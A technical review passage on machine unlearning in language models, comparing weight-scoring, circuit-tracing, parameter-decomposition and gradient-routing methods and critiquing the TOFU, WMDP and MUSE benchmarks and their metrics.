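Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, looked for hidden knowledge in language models' activations. They paired each question about a concept with a copy that used invented names, such as "Alex Ryden" for Harry Potter, and subtracted the copy's hidden state from the original's. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the concept, and scatter if it doesn't. The team calls this scattering activation fragmentation.

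One of their scores averages the differences within small groups of questions, scales each average to length 1 and takes the mean squared distance between the scaled averages. The squared distance is 0.4 for two directions with a cosine of 0.8 and 2 for two at right angles. For Llama-3-8B, the score was 0.42 on Harry Potter and 1.27 on TOFU's invented authors, which the model had never seen. Harry Potter scored lower in all ten models tested.

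Knowledge may not be the only reason. The Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions came from a pool of many authors, so their differences might scatter regardless of what the models know. The fragmentation score also didn't track how well models answered. Gemma-2B got only 4.2% of the Harry Potter questions right but had the lowest score, 0.22, while Qwen2.5-14B got 32.3% right and scored 1.12.

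The team then applied five unlearning methods to three models and three concepts. Gradient ascent on Llama-3-8B reduced word overlap with the forgotten answers to zero but left the geometry nearly unchanged, as expected if the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Across about 45 runs, the strongest correlations between geometry and recovery had absolute values of 0.45 to 0.51, but their direction depended on the recovery test. More fragmentation was associated with less recovery when the test supplied related examples, while more dispersed activations were associated with more recovery in two other tests.

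Only the test with related examples gave a statistically significant result that was stable when Peleg and colleagues left out one run at a time. Even in that test, average recovery was close to zero, so there was little recovery to predict. A high fragmentation score isn't proof that knowledge is gone, because the same geometry may make one kind of recovery harder and another easier.

### Predicting difficulty from circuits

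Attribution before unlearning may show which facts will be hard to unlearn. Cheng and colleagues chose their easy and hard forget sets using a score called Circuit-guided Unlearning Difficulty (CUD), which depends on two reference circuits.

To find the references, they search the forget set for a small subset whose loss is as high as possible after unlearning. These are the easy examples, because the model has forgotten them. A second search finds the hard examples, whose loss is lowest. The team repeats both searches with five random seeds, keeps only the examples selected every time, and then traces a circuit for each group in the original model.

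If an example's circuit has similarity $s_E$ to the easy circuit and $s_H$ to the hard one, its score is

$$\text{CUD}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

With $s_E=0.7$ and $s_H=0.4$, the score is $0.3/(0.3+0.6)=0.33$, which is on the easy side. The score is relative, so an example that resembles neither reference gets 0.5 if both similarities are equally low.

The table gives the TOFU results for each method. Efficacy is 100 minus the word overlap with the forgotten answers. UNDIAL trains a model on adjusted versions of its own outputs.

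| Method | Usual set | Hard set | Easy set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 43.4 | 33.2 | 50.4 |
| NPO | 54.0 | 35.7 | 57.9 |
| SimNPO | 65.5 | 47.9 | 67.3 |
| UNDIAL | 68.3 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Average | 57.8 | 43.7 | 61.1 |

Hard sets lowered efficacy by 14.1 points on average, and easy sets raised it by 3.3. The searches for reference examples used gradient difference, but the hard sets caused even larger drops for NPO and SimNPO, so the score isn't specific to that method. The score had almost no correlation with text length (−0.02). However, Cheng and colleagues give only one efficacy figure from before unlearning, 22.0. If the model knew the hard examples better to begin with, that could explain part of the gap.

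The longer, deeper pathways of hard examples were visible in individual edges. The edge from MLP 9 directly to the output appeared in 36.0% of hard circuits and 20.0% of easy ones, while the edge from MLP 2 to MLP 6 appeared in 22.6% of hard circuits and 46.6% of easy ones. Both groups used both edges and differed only in how often.

Easy circuits also reused a small set of edges more often, while hard circuits spread over many rarely used ones. Cheng and colleagues consider this consistent with redundant representations, but they did not measure redundancy. They counted edges across circuits for different questions, which can use different edges even if each question depends on a single route. The link between redundancy and difficulty is therefore conjecture. Researchers could test it by disabling the main pathway for a hard example and checking whether another pathway still produces the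 answer.

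## Parameter decomposition and gradient routing

The attribution methods described so far take a trained network and score the parts defined by its architecture, such as weights, neurons and layers. Parameter decomposition instead learns its own parts, which add up to the original weights. With gradient routing, developers choose before training where the network will store material that someone may want to remove later, so they don't have to search for it afterward.

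### APD: components that add up to the network

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and write it as a sum of other vectors, called parameter components. A component can span many layers, so a single component could hold a fact that is scattered across them. Components can also share a weight, which a mask can't divide between them. If a weight is 0.8, for example, one component might supply 0.5 of it and another 0.3.

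Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains the components with three losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- The minimality loss uses gradients to score each component on each input, keeps only the highest-scoring few, and trains those to reproduce the network's output on their own.
- The simplicity loss penalises components that span many layers or have a high rank. (A matrix of rank one reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.)

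APD succeeded on toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers knew. One network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. But every component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. APD also has the same weakness as gradient scores at an OR gate.

### SPD: testing components by random ablation

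Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped gradient attribution because it often estimates causal importance poorly. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. Small auxiliary networks then predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g_c(x)$, a number between 0 and 1, for every input $x$. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

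$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c,\qquad r_c\in[0,1]$$

SPD draws $r_c$ at random. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1. The masked network has to give the same output as the original, so a low importance is a prediction that the network can do without the subcomponent, wholly or partly. The full loss is

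$$\mathcal L_{\text{SPD}}=\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{random masks}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{one layer at a time}}+\beta_3\sum_c|g_c(x)|^p$$

The two middle terms measure how far the masked network's output is from the original network's, one with every layer masked and the other with one layer masked at a time. The last term pushes the importances down. Without it, the auxiliary networks could mark every subcomponent as essential without penalty. SPD decomposed harder toy models than APD could, but Bushnaq and colleagues did not try it on a language model.

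### VPD: choosing the worst masks

Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that decompositions trained only on random masks could fail badly under masks chosen to do harm. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an opponent that adjusts $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible:

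$$\mathcal L_{\text{VPD}}=\beta_1\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}+\beta_2\mathcal L_{\text{random masks}}+\beta_3\mathcal L_{\text{importance}}+\beta_4\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}+\beta_5\mathcal L_{\Delta}$$

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. It penalizes one subcomponent that matters on half of the inputs slightly more than two that each matter on a quarter. The last term shrinks $\Delta$, the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. VPD gives $\Delta$ an importance of 0 on every input.

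The team decomposed about 28 million parameters, which is all but the embeddings of a four-layer language model with 67 million. Llama-3.1-8B, which MANSU edits, has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the team decomposed. VPD allowed for up to 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of them ever mattered, and an average of 205 mattered at each position in a text.

With no masking, the subcomponents predicted text almost as well as the original model, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. Random masks raised the loss to 2.84, a level the original model had reached about 27% of the way through its training. The decomposition held up less well against adversarially chosen masks. The masked model's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents still ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues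 want more robustness than this but not complete robustness, since an unrestricted adversary could add up tiny amounts of harmless noise from thousands of idle subcomponents.

### What the masking rule does at an OR gate

The toy OR gate shows how decomposition might treat redundant pathways. This is an inference from the published masking rule, not an experimental result.

Suppose subcomponents A and B each supply one input to the gate at a strength of 1. With masks $m_A$ and $m_B$, the output is the smaller of 1 and $m_A+m_B$. The lowest masks allowed are the importances themselves, so the output is safe under every allowed mask only if

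$$g_A+g_B\ge 1$$

The two importances can't both be 0, because the masks could then remove A and B at once. Training pushes the importances toward the safe choice with the lowest penalty, $g_A^p+g_B^p$.

| $g_A$, $g_B$ | Lowest possible output | Penalty, $p=0.5$ | Penalty, $p=1$ | Penalty, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½, ½ | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.5 |
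| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When $p$ is below 1, the safe choice with the lowest penalty is to call one pathway essential and the other unimportant, and nothing in the gate determines which. When $p$ is above 1, splitting the importance between the two pathways gives a lower penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues use $p=0.3$ when they trace the circuit for a particular prompt, which favours calling only one pathway essential.

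If a researcher then deletes every subcomponent that VPD marks as important for a fact the model should forget, A is removed but B stays, so the gate is still active. B's importance of 0 means only that the network can lose B while it keeps A. Because of this gap between faithfulness and completeness, VPD's guarantee is more useful for the retain set than for the forget set. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss erasing biology knowledge by masking subcomponents that matter only in biological contexts. They require the model to behave as before on other subjects, which doesn't ensure that the biology knowledge is gone.

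Random masks become much less informative as the number of copies grows. If all the copies have an importance of 0, the chance that $n$ random masks add up to less than 1 is $1/n!$, which is one in two for two copies and one in 3.6 million for ten. SPD could therefore assign all ten copies an importance of 0 and almost never be penalized. A perfect opponent would set all ten masks to 0, but VPD's opponent follows the gradient. From a typical random start, the ten masks add up to about 5, where the gate's output is flat and the gradient is zero. The adversarial search could therefore fail for the same reason that EAP fails at an OR gate.

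### Active together, or needed together

In both SPD and VPD, researchers group subcomponents that the network repeatedly uses together, because these may belong to one mechanism. Whether this grouping would reunite A and B depends on where they are.

If A and B are in the same matrix, are always active together and write in the same direction, one rank-one subcomponent can hold both. It would supply 2 to the gate, so it would need an importance of only ½. The penalty would be $0.5^p$, which is less than 1 for any positive $p$. Training would favour merging them, and deleting the merged subcomponent would remove both pathways.

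Pathways in different layers can't share a subcomponent, so only the later grouping step could link them. VPD groups subcomponents whose importances rise and fall together. With the one-sided choice, B's importance is 0 whenever A's is 1, so the grouping would keep them apart. The two inputs to an OR gate are active together without being needed together, but the grouping depends only on whether they are needed. If B isn't needed on any input, VPD might not count it among the 10,000 subcomponents that matter.

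In one example, Bushnaq and colleagues removed two subcomponents, separately and together, from a circuit that predicts a closing angle bracket. The bracket's probability fell from 0.547 in the intact model to 0.158 without one subcomponent, 0.243 without the other and 0.046 without both. Removing either one alone clearly lowered the probability, so this pair isn't an OR gate.

They also edited the model by hand, changing what one subcomponent writes so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. A LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. One trained on ten examples did better than the hand edit on nearby text but worse across the whole dataset. The team describes the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have subcomponents devoted to emoticons. Adding a behavior is also an easier test than removing a fact that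 the model may be able to retrieve by a second route. The papers on APD, SPD and VPD contain no results on TOFU, WMDP or MUSE.

### AI Engram: a decomposition by formula

One decomposition method does have results on TOFU. *AI Engram* calculates the part of each weight matrix $W$ that serves the forget set, with no training:

$$W^+=W\,\Sigma^+\big(\Sigma^++\Sigma^-\big)^{\dagger}$$

The matrices $\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ summarise the inputs that $W$ receives on the forget and retain data, and $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. Suppose those inputs vary in two perpendicular directions, with average squared components of 9 and 1 on the forget data and 1 and 9 on the retain data. $W^+$ then contains 90% of $W$'s response to the first direction and 10% of its response to the second. Unlearning subtracts $W^+$, multiplied by a chosen strength, from $W$.

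The formula does not use the output, so it can detect a pathway even when the output is flat. If the forget data activate both signals leading into the toy OR gate and the retain data activate neither, $W^+$ contains both weights in full, and subtracting it closes both pathways. If the retain data activate the same signals, the subtraction removes only part of each weight. This too is an inference from the formula. Because the formula ignores the output, the edit can also remove responses that have no effect on the answer.

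In a test of forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, the method achieved a combined accuracy score of 0.984 at its best strength, compared with 0.878 for SalUn and 0.999 for a retrained network. At the default strength of 1, it scored 0.930, below the 0.952 of plain fine-tuning, so the result depended on tuning the strength.

On TOFU, with Llama-3.2-1B and 10% of the authors to forget, the method adjusted its strength layer by layer. Its forget quality, the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, was −0.06 (p ≈ 0.86), the best of the methods tested. Utility was 0.926, compared with 0.993 for the retrained model. Its weak point was privacy, where it scored 0.645 while NPO, SimNPO and a related method called AltPO scored between 0.92 and 0.95. All three also had better overall scores. Applying the formula took about two minutes, while methods that train took tens of minutes.

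*QR-Erase* (2026) also edits subspaces instead of single weights and includes a test on TOFU. In that test, restricting the edit to selected layers improved the balance between forgetting and utility, while changing the matrix factorisation made little difference.

### Gradient routing: choosing the location first

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network each training example can change. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss $L$ to find the gradient at every component $v$. Gradient routing multiplies the gradient on each connection by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the example $z$:

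$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha^{z}_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L(z)}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u(z)}{\partial v}$$

The sum runs over the components $u$ that receive $v$'s output, and the tilde marks a gradient that has passed through the masks. If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. If an $\alpha$ is 0, no gradient from the example flows back through that connection. The masks don't change the forward pass, so each prediction still uses the whole network. *LACUNA* used a similar restriction to plant personal details in known weights, but gradient routing uses it so that the region can be deleted afterwards.

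For unlearning, the team uses a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. They add new neurons to some of the layers.
2. They train the network from scratch. On chosen tokens in the forget set, they reduce the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes to below zero, so the new neurons do most of the learning.
3. They delete the new neurons and briefly fine-tune the rest on retain data to repair the damage.

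If the forget set is fully labelled, it can just be left out of training. Routing has an advantage when the labels are incomplete, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled examples builds useful features in the new neurons. Those neurons also respond to similar, unlabelled examples and improve the predictions on them, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

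The gradient on the correct token's logit shows how this works. It has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of that token. If the new neurons raise $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the gradient shrinks from 0.9 to 0.1, so training does little to build a copy of the same computation in the rest of the network. The flat gradient that hides a redundant pathway from attribution in a trained network can therefore make one less likely to form during training. The team proposed absorption to explain its results, but the comparison with the OR gate is an inference.

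Absorption fails if the new neurons are absent when the network processes unlabelled examples. DEMix, an older design, sends labelled forget data to a forget module and everything else, including unlabelled forget data, to a retain module. Deleting the forget module removed the knowledge only when every forget example had a label.

### Early results and their cost

Cloud and colleagues first trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to make it forget those about forests and trees, which made up 20% of the data. When some of the forest and tree stories were unlabeled, gradient routing made the model forget more than data filtering did, even after retraining on 64 such stories. With complete labels, filtering was the most resistant to retraining, and routing was no better than RMU once the team corrected for its general loss of quality. The more data they routed,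 the worse the model performed on other stories.

They then trained a model with 700 million parameters and routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP's biology documents and by 1.94 on general web text. A short round of fine-tuning on web text reversed most of this damage. After further retraining on two of the biology documents, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above on web text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the neurons had stored information about more than those words. These figures measure how well the model predicts documents, not how well it answers WMDP's questions.

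### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found that masking gradients at activations disturbed training and let some forget data affect other weights. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), calculates all gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the forget data.

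| Training example | Forward pass | Weights it updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | Whole network | Reserved region only |
| Labelled retain | Reserved region switched off | All the others |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The retain examples teach the network to manage without the reserved region, which limits the damage when the researchers delete it.

The team tested SGTM by removing biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, using imperfect labels from an ordinary classifier. At any given level of general performance, SGTM left the model with less biology knowledge than filtering did. SGTM needed about 6% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

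They then retrained the model on biology until its loss returned to that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million tokens after SGTM and 13 million after RMU. A model trained without the labelled biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well needed 92 million. If SGTM had left a large second copy of the biology knowledge elsewhere in the network, relearning should have been faster than in these filtered models, but it was not.

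Some forget data still leaks into other weights. In a separate test on English and Spanish stories, the leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but all of these models are far smaller than current language models.

### Removable modules and later work

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends routing to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP module to every layer for each sensitive subject. A developer can then, for example, switch on the virology modules only for a trusted laboratory.

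The researchers trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. After a subject was removed, the model resisted retraining on it about as well as models trained on filtered data, and clearly better than models that were made to unlearn it after training. GRAM's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM needed one training run to cover five combinations of subjects, while filtering would need five.

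The separation is deliberately incomplete. In the 800-million-parameter experiment, batches on a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights half the time, because more sharing makes the model better at the subject when that subject's modules are on. The retraining attack used only 512 sequences, or about half a million tokens. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge even from a filtered model.

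In October 2026, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* applied the idea to reinforcement learning. The model has two small sets of added weights, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. When a detector flags unintended behaviour, the update skips the retain adapter and doubles for the forget adapter, which keeps the total training pressure about the same. The experiments used models with 135 million and 8 billion parameters.

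Routing during pretraining can't help with a model that has already been trained, or with a deletion request for a person whose data nobody labeled beforehand. Shilov and colleagues point to a method for trained models, Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons and then discards those neurons. The original weights have already learned the knowledge, so any pathway the method fails to redirect would remain.

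## How the two families compare on TOFU, WMDP and MUSE

Developers who did not route gradients during training have to search the finished model, with gradient scores or by tracing circuits. The published tests don't show which method works better for unlearning. Researchers have tested gradient scores mostly on TOFU and circuits mostly on WMDP, and the studies that include both families also vary the budget or the training method.

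The table lists the main comparisons. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) introduced MANSU, which edits five MLP layers and enlarges small changes so that they survive quantization. Guo and colleagues used none of the three benchmarks, but matched the number of trainable weights and ran a relearning test.

| Study | Methods compared | Model and data | Unit selected | Share of weights trained | Forget loss | Random control | Relearning or quantization test | Best result |
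|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | WAGLE, pruning scores | LLaMA2-7B on TOFU, Zephyr-7B on WMDP | Single weights | 80–95% | Gradient difference, NPO, refusal | Yes | Neither | WAGLE, narrowly |
| Lee and colleagues, existing scores | Activations, MemFlex, WAGLE | Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B on TOFU | Value vectors | About 2% | NPO | Yes | Neither | Random selection |
| Lee and colleagues, planted facts | The true storage region | Same | Value vectors | About 2% | Weighted ascent, NPO, DPO, RMU | Yes | Neither | No clear difference |
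| *CLUE* | CLUE, WAGLE, DEPN, MEMIT, PCGU | Zephyr-7B on WMDP | Whole components (CLUE) | 56–58% for CLUE, 90% for WAGLE | Refusal | No | Neither | CLUE |
| Sadhu and colleagues | MANSU, gradient ascent, NPO and others | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B on WMDP and MUSE | Whole MLP layers | 11% (Llama) | Gradient ascent with a retain penalty | One random circuit | Quantization | MANSU on general knowledge, mixed on forgetting |
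| Guo and colleagues | Fact lookup, causal tracing, attribution patching | Three models on sports facts and CounterFact | Attention and MLP matrices | Equal across these methods | A new answer, or log(1 − p) | Yes | Relearning | Fact lookup |

The 2% in two of the rows is 10% of the value vectors, which hold less than a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's weights.

### Gradient-chosen layers against MANSU's circuit

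One of MANSU's baselines allows a nearly direct comparison of the two families. It applies gradient ascent to MLP layers 14 to 16, which Sadhu and colleagues say they selected by gradient sensitivity. In the table, lower forget scores and higher MMLU scores are better. All figures are percentages, measured before quantization.

| Model and forget set | Forget score, gradient-chosen layers | Forget score, MANSU | MMLU, gradient-chosen layers | MMLU, MANSU |
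|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, biosecurity | 54.7 | 43.0 | 48.3 | 57.3 |
| Llama, chemistry | 42.7 | 33.3 | 52.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama, cybersecurity | 28.3 | 32.3 | 48.0 | 58.6 |
| Llama, MUSE | 0.0 | 0.5 | 58.3 | 59.1 |
| Qwen, biosecurity | 26.0 | 61.7 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen, chemistry | 31.3 | 30.7 | 55.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen, cybersecurity | 43.0 | 49.7 | 71.0 | 72.1 |
| Qwen, MUSE | 2.0 | 2.1 | 72.3 | 73.7 |

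The gradient-chosen layers gave the lower forget score in five of the eight tests, while MANSU kept more general knowledge in all eight. After 4-bit quantization, MANSU had the lower forget score in four tests and the baseline in three, with one tie.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of layer choice, because MANSU also protects the retain set and enforces a minimum change, while the baseline does neither. A fair test would run MANSU's training on layers 14 to 16.

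The two searches also found some of the same layers. MANSU's five-layer circuit includes layer 14, one of the three gradient-chosen layers, and a ten-layer version includes all three. Sadhu and colleagues treat this as independent support for the circuit, but the support is weak because three neighbouring layers picked at random would all fall inside the ten-layer circuit about 13% of the time.

### Why the studies disagree

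The choice of forget loss can affect forgetting far more than the mask does. In Jia and colleagues' TOFU tests, changing the loss moved the forgetting score by as much as 44 points, while adding WAGLE's mask moved it by at most 2 points.

The best selection method can also depend on the loss. Qian and colleagues designed a score that ranks weights for the loss in use, and compared it with ten other selection methods on the Natural-TOFU dataset. With NPO and SimNPO, the average margin favoured their score in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. With gradient difference, the rankings varied substantially across parts of the data, and several other methods still outperformed their score.

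The studies also used different retain data. Jia and colleagues trained on an ordinary retain set, Lee and colleagues used no retain data, CLUE used narrow tasks such as sentiment classification, and Sadhu and colleagues used MMLU questions. These differences may be one reason WAGLE did worse on MMLU in the CLUE comparison than in its own study.

Circuit size also has a large effect. When Sadhu and colleagues varied the size of MANSU's circuit, Llama's accuracy on the biosecurity forget questions fell from 51.1% with three layers to 43.0% with five, 38.1% with ten and 36.2% with fifteen. This 15-point drop is about twice the gap between MANSU's circuit and a random one of the same size.

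Even the reported budgets can be hard to compare. CLUE's figure of 56% to 58% is an average over the model's weight matrices, so a small key matrix counts as much as an MLP matrix 14 times its size. In each layer of Zephyr-7B, three of the seven matrices (43%) are MLP matrices, but they hold about 81% of the layer's weights. *CLUE* reports conflict neurons in nearly all the MLPs. If CLUE trained those MLPs whole, it updated more than 80% of the weights, which is much closer to WAGLE's 90% than the reported 56% to 58% is.

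The conversion from circuits to weights adds another difference. MANSU ranks whole MLP layers by the summed scores of their incoming edges. A layer with 30 minor edges scoring 0.4 each totals 12, so it ranks above a layer with a single important edge scoring 10. If unlearning then fails, the circuit may have been right and the conversion at fault. Success doesn't show that the circuit was right either, because training can change any weight in a selected layer.

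### How the stopping point can reverse a ranking

As unlearning continues, a model forgets more of the target material but also loses more general ability, and studies evaluate it at different points. Sadhu and colleagues say they chose the MANSU checkpoint with the lowest forget accuracy among those that lost no more than 8 points on MMLU. Their baselines can't all have followed that rule, since gradient ascent on every weight lowered Llama's MMLU score by 37 points in the biosecurity test. An earlier checkpoint from the same run might have compared better. The CLUE team trained every method for six epochs and compared the final results.

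The invented percentages below show why this matters.

| Training steps | Method A, forgetting | Method A, utility | Method B, forgetting | Method B, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 99 | 20 | 99 |
| 200 | 60 | 95 | 45 | 98 |
| 300 | 70 | 85 | 65 | 95 |
| 400 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

After 200 steps, A looks better than B, with 15 points more forgetting for 3 points less utility, but after 400 steps B is ahead on both measures.

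Comparing the methods at equal utility corrects for their different speeds, but which one forgets more still depends on the utility level chosen. At 99% utility, A has forgotten 40% and B 20%, while at 95%, A has forgotten 60% and B 65%. Because the two curves cross, no single point can represent them, so Lee and colleagues also measured the area under each curve.

### Testing the metrics themselves

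Even a perfectly matched comparison is only as reliable as its metrics. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested 12 metrics on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They first tested each metric's faithfulness, training 30 models that learned the forget set in various formats and 30 that did not. Faithfulness is the AUC with which the metric separates the two groups.

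The second test measured robustness. They started with about 400 unlearned models and, for each metric, kept those that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and that the metric judged to have forgotten. They then quantized these models or retrained them on the forget set. For relearning, they compared how much each unlearned model's score recovered with how much a model that had never seen the forget set gained:

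$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{gain of the model that never saw the data}}{\text{gain of the unlearned model}},\;1\right)$$

If the first gains 0.2 and the second 0.4, $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model still had a head start. The table shows some of the results; the best possible score is 1. Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
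|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Training-data attack (MinK) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, the basis of Lee and colleagues' AUES, came out best overall. The metrics used in the benchmarks did less well. TOFU's forget quality depends on the truth ratio, which separated the two groups of models best, but many models that passed this metric regained the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them. MUSE bases its memory scores on word overlap and its privacy score on an attack that tries to identify training data.

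The faithfulness test's 60 models had either learned the facts or never seen them. It leaves out the hardest case, a model that learned the facts and then had them suppressed, so a high AUC doesn't show that a metric can detect suppressed knowledge. Only the robustness tests address this, and they can't reveal a second pathway that neither quantization nor retraining reactivates.

Dorna and colleagues also ranked eight unlearning methods by the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53, and gradient difference came last with 0.009 because its privacy score was only 0.003. With an ordinary average, gradient difference would have come second, since it scored 0.97 for forgetting. The retrained model scored only 0.31 for forgetting, so 0.97 suggests overshooting. None of the eight methods scores weights or traces circuits, so the ranking can't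 show which family is better.

### Removal, suppression and the case against TOFU

*Position* (2024) argues that unlearning benchmarks are weak measures of progress, mainly because researchers can easily tailor a method to a fixed list of forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP appeared in 31% of the papers it surveyed. The TOFU and WMDP papers had warned against reading too much into their scores, but most later studies cited the benchmarks uncritically.

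*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", argues that the benchmarks often don't measure the effect of deleting data. TOFU's original design compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, but several later studies dropped that comparison and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as success. WMDP has no defined set of training data to delete. A lower score shows that a model has become worse at answering hazardous questions, which may be all a developer wants, but not that it resembles a model that never learned the material.

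*K-Bench* (2026) adds that TOFU, MUSE and WMDP each test a single output channel, such as direct answers or multiple-choice selections, so information may still be recoverable through another channel. It overstates the problem when it says that a model that refuses to answer gets a high forget quality score on TOFU, since Maini and colleagues' refusal training scored poorly on that metric.

The choice of retain set can also make a test easier. In preliminary experiments for *LACUNA*, some methods unlearned poorly when the forget and retain sets contained the same type of personal information, so all its main experiments use different types, such as email addresses in one set and phone numbers in the other. A real deletion request would be closer to the harder setup, since a company has to remove one person's phone number while keeping everyone else's.

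*CLUE* avoids TOFU for a different reason, arguing that the benchmark's fine-tuning step alters the circuits for other tasks and makes the results less credible. This premise fits the shifts that *Navigating by Old Maps* found during fine-tuning. But researchers can trace the circuits after fine-tuning, in the same model they apply unlearning to. A more serious worry is that a model may store facts learned in brief fine-tuning differently from facts learned throughout pretraining.

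Leaving out TOFU also has a drawback, because WMDP provides no retrained model for comparison. MUSE does, but it also relies on fine-tuning, so CLUE's objection would apply to it too. Sadhu and colleagues list TOFU among their benchmarks for Qwen, but their main results don't include it. As a result, neither CLUE nor MANSU has a published comparison with a retrained model.

### What each search costs

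Scoring weights by gradients is cheap. WAGLE's mask took only about four minutes, though DEPN's sampling along a path needs more passes.

Finding circuits takes more computation because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. By the same counting method, GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million. At ten tests a second, ACDC would need about 44 hours to test each of Llama's edges once.

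EAP-IG avoids this by estimating all the edges together. Sadhu and colleagues spent 20 minutes tracing MANSU's circuit on one H200 GPU, 8 minutes estimating which weights mattered to the retain set, 14 minutes training the circuit and 3 minutes testing the quantized model. By comparison, gradient ascent on the three gradient-chosen layers took 10 minutes and NPO took 18.

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than time. In their software, splitting the model across several GPUs set every edge score to zero without any error message, so MANSU would have picked its layers arbitrarily. This is a limitation of the software, not of circuits in general, but it means the model has to fit on one GPU. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, which nearly fills the H200's 141 GB before any gradients are stored.

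CLUE has to run noising and denoising searches for two circuits. Its developers used 16 A100 GPUs, and training took about five minutes per 100 steps. Guo and colleagues' method also takes a researcher's time, because part of the search is manual.

In their survey, Li and colleagues rate all locate-then-unlearn methods as medium on efficiency because attribution can be computationally intensive. This rating fits circuit tracing better than it fits WAGLE, which the survey also classes as locate-then-unlearn. Using more compute to find a circuit also doesn't guarantee better unlearning. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and applying circuits, reports several measures separately because a circuit that scores well on one, such as reproducing the model's behaviour, may do poorly in a practical application.

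### The missing tests

No published study appears to compare a weight score such as WAGLE's with a circuit search such as EAP-IG on TOFU, WMDP or MUSE using the same budget, loss and retain data. Qian and colleagues come closest. They fix the budget and compare many selection methods under each loss, but they do so to test whether one new score beats the others, not to compare the two families.

There also appears to be no unlearning benchmark with known duplicate pathways. *MIB* cites earlier circuit benchmarks with known answers, but researchers built those circuits by hand for fairly simple tasks. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) tests whether metrics can distinguish removal from suppression in models that handle both images and text. This is a related problem, but testing it doesn't require a known duplicate pathway.

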